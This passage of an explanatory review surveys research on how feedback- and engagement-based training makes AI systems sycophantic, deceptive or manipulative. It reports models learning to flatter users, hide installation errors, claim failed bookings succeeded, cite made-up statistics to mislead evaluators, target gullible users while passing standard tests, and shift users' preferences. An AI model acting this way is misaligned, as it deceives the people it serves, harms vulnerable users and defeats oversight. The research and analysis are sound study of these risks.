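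The team tested whether human feedback encouraged this by analysing 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from raters. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and the team fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but raters also favoured truthful responses, a preference that conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

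"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether replies that agree with a user's mistake can win approval, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a language model generated 4,096 replies that agreed with the user, and a reward model selected the most persuasive. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred this reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the user's error, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeable reply 45% of the time. Human raters also favoured corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not necessarily hold the misconceptions and had no internet access, so a well-argued falsehood can win approval even from someone it does not flatter.

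Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced other kinds. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed.

### When preference training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes agreement more common. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Since the best policy under a KL penalty of strength τ reweights responses by exp(r/τ), agreement becomes more common exactly when

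average of exp(r/τ) over agreeing responses > average of exp(r/τ) over correcting responses,

where both averages use the original model's probabilities.

Suppose that a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and that every correction scores 0.5. The table shows how often the trained model agrees under two invented reward models. The first gives every agreeing response a score of 1, and the second gives one in ten a score of 3 and the rest 0.

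| Penalty strength τ | Every agreeing response scores 1 | One in ten scores 3, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 30.6% |
| 0.5 | 40.5% | 79.1% |

The second reward model gives corrections a higher average score than agreement, 0.5 against 0.3, so light training slightly reduces agreement. Stronger training increases agreement because it favours the few agreeing responses with very high scores. Developers who checked only the average scores, or only the effects of light training, would wrongly expect agreement to keep falling.

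The change also depends on the original model. If that model agrees with a fraction p of false beliefs, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is close to zero for a model that hardly ever agrees.

Shapira and colleagues trace the scores back to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model describes raters' choices correctly, the average reward favours agreement whenever the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are above zero. This is different from asking which side wins more comparisons. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten agreeing replies. They choose nine of the replies over the correction 55% of the time and the tenth, which is absurd, only 5% of the time. The average log-odds are

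0.9 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −0.11,

so the average reward favours the correction, although agreement won in nine of the ten match-ups.

This bias favours whatever the user believes, so it can appear on both sides of a political question. Developers can't remove it by collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side.

To see how common the problem is, the team took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This helps to explain how optimisation could have mixed effects in the earlier study, since the overall result depends on the mix of prompts.

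*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that asking people which response is better builds in a bias towards agreement, because a single choice can't express everything they care about and agreement looks like quality. If so, no amount of preference data would fix the problem. This is convincing for more data of the same kind, which would only measure the raters' bias more precisely. But the reward models favoured correction on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, so comparisons do not always reward agreement. The result also depends on who makes the comparisons.

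Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on comparisons made by the person who wrote the prompt produces more sycophancy than training on comparisons made by somebody else. A user who holds a false belief tends to prefer the response that agrees with it, while an independent rater may recognise that the belief is false. If the conjecture is right, companies that replace paid raters with their own users will increase sycophancy. None of these studies has tested the conjecture directly.

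### How people respond to agreeable advice

Much of the advice people ask for has no answer that a researcher can look up. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, the researchers therefore measured how often chatbots affirm what a user has done or plans to do. They tested 11 models on three sets of prompts:

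- On 3,027 requests for advice, models affirmed the user's action 48% more often than people did. The human rate was 39%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, models affirmed the user in 51% of cases. The researchers had picked posts where the forum's verdict went against the writer, so the human rate was zero.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, including deception and forgery, models affirmed the action in 47% of cases.

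Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. That number matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. It can't be an ordinary ratio across all the prompts because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, which newer models have since overtaken, so current rates may differ.

The team also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the Reddit forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either affirming or critical. The table shows the effect of the affirming version on ratings from 1 to 7, for the third experiment and one of the other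 two.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Their judgements of the dispute did not differ significantly depending on whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, or whether they believed a human or an AI had written it. Participants often described the affirming chatbots as objective or fair.

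A company that trained on ratings or return visits would therefore favour the version that made people less willing to apologise. However, the experiments compared affirmation only with criticism, because participants tended to read neutral replies as affirming. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. The researchers also had only one side's account of the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. The imagined disputes give better evidence of harm to judgement because they had an outside verdict, but the participants had no real relationship at stake.

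People can reasonably want an AI system to agree with them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation deliberately sought affirming replies and found them comforting. Other users found the flattery irritating, or detected it by deliberately proposing bad business ideas, which ChatGPT approved. Some described becoming dependent on its praise.

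Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, but their evidence supports the narrower claim that comfort has value for some users. Posts on Reddit can't show whether people who sought comfort were better off a year later. A chatbot can also be kind to someone who is grieving without endorsing a plan to cut off the rest of the family.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

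A user can read a flattering reply and judge it. But when an AI agent searches the web, runs commands or makes a booking, the user doesn't see much of the work, and approves or disapproves of what the agent reports. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training rewards in this situation.

In their model, the evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief B(s | o) about what really happened, s. The evaluator then judges the work by its expected value under that belief:

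apparent value = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where the sum runs over everything that could have happened and G(s) is its true value. Ordinary RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it learns the apparent value and trains the policy to maximise it.

Suppose an assistant is installing a piece of software, and the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user. A failure with a visible error message is worth −2, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −3, because the user will take longer to notice it. The assistant can also skip the installation, which is worth 0. If the log says nothing, the user thinks there is a probability h that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it skipped the installation. (The example is from Lang and colleagues, with invented numbers.)

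| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value if h = 10% | Apparent value if h = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 1.5 | 2.85 | 1.8 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.3 | −2.4 |

Hiding errors has an apparent value of 3 − 1.5h, so training favours it whenever h is below two thirds. The user never wanted the assistant to hide anything, and every rating was an honest response to what was visible in the log.

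More suspicion helps in this case but causes a different problem in others. Suppose another package always installs correctly but leaves no message, and the assistant can choose to print a long log. Installing quietly is worth 6, and installing with the log is worth 5 because the log annoys the user. If the user believes that silence means success only half the time, and that the assistant otherwise skipped the job, the quiet installation seems worth only 3, so training favours the log.

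Lang and colleagues call the first pattern deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if evaluators' observations are fully determined by what happened, any policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these patterns when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

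The policy that looks best to evaluators has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. Evaluators must therefore either overestimate it more than they do the truly best policy (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification). "Deception" here means systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth. The proof assumes nothing about what the system understands or intends.

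If evaluators knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, they would know how often silence meant failure, and the gap would disappear. Real users don't know this, especially when the company releases a new version every few weeks.

Developers could instead model what evaluators believe and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases, assuming they knew those beliefs exactly. The method led to the best action in three cases, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback could reveal how much the user minded the suppression.

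### Training that made errors harder to spot

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real evaluators. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a hard problem.

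The researchers trained one question-answering model on a reward fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another on a reward fitted to general preferences from a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they found that people checking code usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests available. The correlation between this reward and human evaluations was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

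They then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program in Python. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, earned more for correct judgements, and did not know whether the model had produced the output before or after training. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

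| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing.

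Before training, the models often argued for a wrong answer so badly that evaluators noticed, for example by starting with one option and ending with the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and used selective quotations or made-up statistics. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they often passed every test. They also became more complicated and harder to read.

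Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the result. Nor do a few gullible people, because error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

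The models were small by today's standards, at about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits affected the results. People without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, so evaluators with enough time could tell right answers from wrong ones. But users seldom spend even three minutes checking a reply. The results also cast doubt on the common safeguard of having developers read a sample of outputs. If training selects for errors that people miss, developers are likely to miss them too.

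### Training on simulated users

Flattery and hidden errors work on people in general. A system that knows something about each user can also learn to treat users differently according to what each one rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
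|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always fails out of sight | Claim the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on an action | A user wonders whether to try something risky for the first time | Play down the risks |
| Political questions | A user asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

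The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety. The researchers used a second language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write tens of thousands of opening situations. A third played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. To imitate the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on real products, the researchers marked the top sixteenth of conversations as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad, and discarded the rest.

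They trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which makes responses marked as good more likely and those marked as bad less likely, without needing pairs of responses to the same prompt. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped improving.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour. In most settings, the chatbot showed almost no such behaviour at first and could arrive at it only through random variation in its replies. It still learned it within a few cycles, and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

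The booking setting is an example of deceptive inflation. Users could not see that the tool had failed and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so training favoured replies that concealed the failure.

### Harm confined to 2% of users

Not everyone rewards bad advice, particularly in conversations that resemble therapy, so the team divided the users in that setting into two groups. One group gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habit, and the profiles shown to the chatbot suggested that these users were gullible or overly dependent on it. The other group rewarded sound advice, and their profiles described them as independent.

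Even when exploitable users made up only 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The harm to exploitable users showed little sign of decreasing as their share shrank.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each user gives a reward of 1 to the kind of reply they favour and 0 to the other kind.

| Policy | Average reward |
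|---|---|
| Encourage everyone's habit | 0.02 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 0.98 |
| Encourage the 2%, give the rest sound advice | 1.00 |

Once the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can treat the majority well and the minority badly, so its good behaviour towards the majority no longer protects the minority. A company's dashboard would show approval rising from 98% to 100%.

The chatbot could target exploitable users even without an obvious clue. In further tests with equal numbers of exploitable and other users, when the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned which colour went with which group. When the opening situations were identical, it relied on how users responded during the conversation. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others, so its mistakes began to affect people who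 had never rewarded such behaviour.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained chatbots for sycophancy, using the tests from Sharma and colleagues' study, and for toxic language, using a common test. Even the chatbots trained only on exploitable users often scored about the same as before training. The chatbot trained on a group in which 2% of users were exploitable showed no difference from the original.

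These tests use general questions that contain none of the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. Reading a random sample of real conversations would be more informative, but the sample would have to be large. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them.

The chatbot's written reasoning was also an unreliable guide, since anyone who checked it for openly harmful intentions would seldom have found any. The researchers asked one trained chatbot to reason in a private scratchpad before replying, which it had not done during training. It almost always justified harmful replies as in the user's interest, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This can't establish what the chatbot was trying to do, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

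The team also tried several ways to prevent the behaviour during training. These helped only partly, and in some settings made the remaining problems harder to detect.

### The objection that the users were simulated

All of these conversations were rated by a language model playing the users, and the researchers' instructions determined which users would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some other details were also artificial. The booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who took a risky step then had a good experience, which raised their later ratings.

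They reply that the simulation does not have to describe typical users. If a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, the chatbot may learn to target them. They expect such a minority because some people want their views confirmed, rate a reply long before its consequences appear, or can't see what the chatbot did. A similar experiment on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, since it would repeatedly expose users to a chatbot that was learning to harm them. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that real evaluators approved of wrong answers in a less dangerous setting.

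This is a good answer to the claim that the experiment shows nothing about real products, but it doesn't show how often targeting happens in them. In the simulation, the exploitable users gave consistent ratings, and the training process scored every conversation before choosing the best and worst. Real users react rarely, as Meta found with hearts, and inconsistently, so the same person may reward flattery one day and resent it the next. But if a product has 100 million users, 2% of them is 2 million people, who could provide plenty of examples even if few ever gave feedback.

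Wen and colleagues' experiments provide stronger evidence that training on approval is dangerous in general than that it leads to targeting. Their models had no information about individual evaluators and could learn only what worked on people on average. A chatbot trained on its own users' reactions may have access to their history, worries and responses to its last suggestion, especially if it stores notes between conversations. The same information helps it give better advice, so a company can't remove the opportunity for targeting without losing some of the benefits of personalisation.

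## When the system changes what people want

A chatbot that targets users exploits what each already rewards. A system can also change what its users want, so that they become easier to satisfy or steer. If its reward depends on their behaviour, changing what they want can increase that reward as much as serving them does.

Suppose the health coach gains a third option, which is to suggest the walk with an alarming message about what happens to people who skip it. The message raises compliance to 95%, but the distress it causes reduces the user's benefit by 8 each time, whether or not they walk. Its net benefit is 0.95 × 10 − 8 = 1.5.

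| Suggestion | Average compliance reward | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, with an alarming message | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| One-minute stretch | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Walk, plain suggestion | 0.40 | 4.0 |

A reward based on compliance ranks the alarming message first, and so would one based on minutes walked or blood pressure, because none of these measures records the distress. The developers might even see the switch from stretches to alarming messages as a success, and by these measures users would be slightly better off.

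The message may also have lasting effects. After a month of warnings, a user may dread missing a walk and follow later suggestions without a warning. The early warnings then raise the reward for later suggestions, which gives a system that plans ahead another incentive to send those warnings.

### Systems that shift their own data

Machine learning often assumes that a system's outputs do not affect the data it will receive later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study cases where this assumption fails. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better or by making its users more predictable. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents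 the crashes it predicts.

An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour with ample training, and hidden if it would not. Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to find out which training methods reveal an incentive to shift the data.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. Predicting above 0.5 therefore adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but removes the other number's variance from the error in the next.

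The second test is a game in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Always cooperating yields 0 per round and always defecting yields −0.5, but defecting yields more in any single round. The researchers told the learner to consider only the current round, so it passes the test if it defects. Cooperating is a failure because it gives up reward now to change later conditions.

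Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that had just cooperated started the next round with an advantage of 1, so the selection step favoured learners that cooperated often, even though no individual learner took later rounds into account.

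Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the game in three of five runs without any such selection. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience was of cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, or defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. It therefore estimated cooperation to be about as valuable as defection.

The team also simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in any topic it showed them, and used the service more if they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, but users' interests changed faster and further. The simulation guaranteed some change, so the result shows only that the training method increased it. The team also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier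 actions. This largely solved the problem in the two tests but not in the recommender.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a product for a week and keep the one with the best retention. Even if they trained every version on immediate reactions, choosing between versions this way favours any effect that raises retention within the week, including effects on what users want.

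### An early recommender simulation

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. Users with particular tastes chose more predictably, so they were easier to engage. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the whole interaction.

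| How the chosen items score | Each step separately | Whole interaction |
|---|---|---|
| By users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items users chose scored slightly below zero when judged by their initial tastes. The planning recommender had moved most users towards the same narrow set of tastes. The step-by-step recommender also did this, but much less. When the researchers penalised such shifts, the planning recommender's engagement fell to 5.28 and its score by users' initial tastes rose to 6.21.

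The researchers deliberately chose a set-up in which the recommender would act on its incentive to shift users' tastes. The simulation therefore shows that ordinary training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would do so with real users.

### A model in which the judge can change

The table above scores the same choices in three ways, and standard reinforcement learning does not specify which of them matters. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define a model that makes the choice explicit, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has these parts:

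- s is the state of the outside world.
- θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning the preferences, beliefs and moods that affect their judgement.
- a is the system's action.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to what happened.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores depend on which of the two he is:

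| | Natural Bob | Conspiracy theorist Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| The system shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

A recommender that maximises engagement over time roughly maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step:

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Over H steps, doing nothing earns a reward of 10H. Showing conspiracy theories every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing earns more over one or two steps, but showing conspiracy theories earns 100 against 30 over three steps, and 800 against 100 over ten. Natural Bob would score those ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000.

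Concluding from these scores that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that scores from different versions of him can be compared and added up. Natural Bob could protect himself by scoring the first step at −10,000, and conspiracy-theorist Bob could respond by raising his own scores. Carroll and colleagues see no obvious way to settle this conflict.

### How far ahead the system plans

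The planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the system counts. Bob's example suggests keeping it short, because influence often lowers reward at first and raises it later. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for deterministic settings with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. Influence is optimal over a long enough horizon if the average reward per step after the change is higher than the system could ever achieve without it. This is because the reward lost in bringing about the change is limited, while the gain keeps accumulating.

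A short horizon also prevents some kinds of influence that take longer to work, but it can encourage others whose harms appear only later. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations, so a recommender optimised only for the next click will keep showing it. This problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Planning further ahead could make the alarming coach send fewer alarms or more. Suppose 10% of users who receive an alarming message delete the app that day after responding to it. Over one or two days, alarms still get slightly more compliance than stretches. Over 30 days, they produce about 9 completed suggestions per user, compared with 27 for stretches, so a coach that plans a month ahead would go back to stretches, which are even less useful. If the alarms instead made users anxious and obedient for months, planning ahead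 would favour alarms even more.

Companies already use longer horizons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has deployed rewards for deeper sessions and for adopting new uses of the site, after these rewards improved engagement and retention in tests. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender whose designers assumed that it satisfies users in the long term by building "item-level listening habits". The recommender forecasts how strong each habit will be, so its objective explicitly values a change in behaviour. A listener may be glad to have such a habit, and neither objective is evidence of manipulation.

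### Whose judgement should count

Changing the horizon does not settle which version of a person the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, using Bob and several other examples. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Problem |
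|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even over a single step, since only the converted Bob judges the result |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Makes Derek a miserable poet, and would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Also makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people improve beyond their natural course |
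| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system leaves the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Usually permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Shows clickbait, and cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | The designers may choose badly, and serving the chosen version can still turn the person into another |
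| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing, as with Bob |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system. From the policies that pass, it picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. Natural Bob rejects the conspiracy theories, so the system does nothing.

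Even this cautious rule can permit something like the coach's alarm. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one less than his target, so an assistant can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His original self scores this outcome at 0, compared with −1 if the assistant does nothing. The anxious Charlie scores it at −5, because he worries and still misses his target. Both the initial reward and ParetoUD favour making him anxious, since every version of Charlie rates this at least as highly as being left alone.

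These small examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule is right for every case, but they point out that people help one another acceptably without such a rule.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign to reduce late-night viewing on a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the app raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one of them appeared in the user's feed.

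The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the campaign group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. The late-night effect shrank afterwards but was still 3.6% in the eighth week. The effect on total use was around 1% for six weeks and then became too small to detect.

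Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender learned from how people responded. It had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and had rarely shown them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate until the reminders supplied it. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the recommender gave these users a larger share of games, anime and sports and a smaller share of books and cars. The categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

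The reminders may instead have worked as advertisements for celebrities or for the app. Users did watch a larger share of what the app recommended, but this increase did not follow the same pattern across categories. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not directly affect, stayed the same. These results make advertising a less likely explanation but don't fully rule it out.

The share of games rose by 3.9% and that of celebrity videos by only 0.6%, which is odd if the recommender had mainly detected a taste for celebrities. The recommender's scores also depend on the time of day, so some of the change in the feed may reflect more viewing at night.

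The experiment gives strong evidence that the campaign changed behaviour, and reasonable evidence that the recommender then adapted. It does not show that users' underlying tastes changed, because the researchers say the recommender discovered tastes that people already had. The study also did not measure sleep or well-being. Some users may have enjoyed a better feed, while others may have been exhausted at work.

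### Influence and training to seek it

A system can influence people without having learned to seek influence. The app's staff designed the sleep campaign and said publicly that they wanted to reduce late-night use. The recommender learned from the results, but the study gives no evidence that it promoted the reminders in order to change anyone.

Experiments with chatbots can have the same limitation. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to talk to AI assistants, some of which had hidden incentives such as encouraging dependence or serving a commercial interest. This design can test how far such an assistant changes people's beliefs, but not whether ordinary training would produce the incentive, because the researchers supplied it.

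The simulations have the opposite weakness because they involved no real people. The trained systems did learn to exploit or change the source of their reward in Krueger and colleagues' tests, in the 2022 recommender simulation, and in the experiments on targeting vulnerable users. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment that none of these studies ran, in which the developers of a live product train several versions with different horizons, randomly assign users to them, and measure users' preferences outside the product before and after.

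It is easy to show that an incentive to influence users is "present", in Krueger and colleagues' terms, often with only arithmetic. It is much harder to show that a commercial system has learned to act on it. Developers still have good reason to look for the incentive before release, because a change of training method can lead the system to act on it even if the reward stays the same.

### The objection that all useful advice changes people

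A good teacher changes what pupils want to read, and a doctor may persuade a patient to want to stop smoking. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people always form their preferences partly through interaction with other people, tools and institutions. Even asking somebody what they want can affect the answer. A coach that had no effect on anyone's preferences would do the job badly, and such a coach may not be possible.

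Carroll and colleagues give a good objection to treating all influence as a fault. In their example, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but a rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

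The difference must therefore come from something the numbers don't measure, such as how the system changes people's minds. Kanwal and Tran propose that a change in someone's values should be coherent, rest on sound beliefs, stay within limits that guard against manipulation, and be one the person endorses on reflection. Endorsement alone would not be enough, because the converted Bob also endorses what happened to him.

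Removing an incentive to change people is also different from forbidding change. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with an incentive to keep preferences fixed would resist changes prompted by good arguments or evidence. A coach without either incentive could still tell Maria what walking does for her blood pressure, and she might change her mind.

Suppose that an accurate explanation raises Maria's chance of taking the walk from 40% to 60% and causes no distress. The expected benefit rises from 4.0 to 6.0, the highest of any option so far. But the explanation's compliance reward is only 0.60, so the coach would still choose the alarm, whose reward is 0.95. If the alarm caused only 3 units of distress instead of 8, its net benefit would be 6.5, and even a reward that measured benefit perfectly would favour frightening her. Maria could still weigh the explanation against what she knows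 about her own life and decide not to go, an advantage that neither reward counts.

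## Corrections and how well they work

A coach rewarded for compliance will send Maria the alarming message. Researchers and companies have tried to prevent such mistakes by asking for feedback later, learning from what users write, modeling impulse and reflection separately, limiting what a system may trade away, or keeping the system uncertain about its goal. Each approach addresses a particular error and leaves others uncorrected.

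### Asking after the consequences

Most products ask for a rating as soon as a conversation ends, when users can only guess how the advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that relying on this guess is the problem, because the system's own words influence it. For example, a shopping chatbot can raise its rating by making a customer expect too much of a television.

One remedy is to show evaluators the outcome of the AI's response before they judge it. Real outcomes take time, and it may be unethical to let people suffer bad ones to collect training data, so a second language model simulates what the user would do next and what would follow. If the simulator predicts the outcome without reading the AI's persuasive language, that language cannot improve the simulated outcome.

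Suppose a customer needs an 8K screen, and a television with a vague description has a 20% chance of having one. Buying the television is worth 1 if it has an 8K screen and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| Who estimates | Estimated chance of 8K | Estimated value of buying |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, after a false assurance | 90% | +0.8 |
| Simulator with a sizeable error | 40% | −0.2 |
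| Somebody with the true probability | 20% | −0.6 |

An immediate rating rewards the false assurance. The simulator still favours the honest answer, even though it estimates twice the true probability. If its estimate were 60%, it would favour the purchase, so its accuracy matters. But the chatbot can't increase the simulator's error by being more persuasive.

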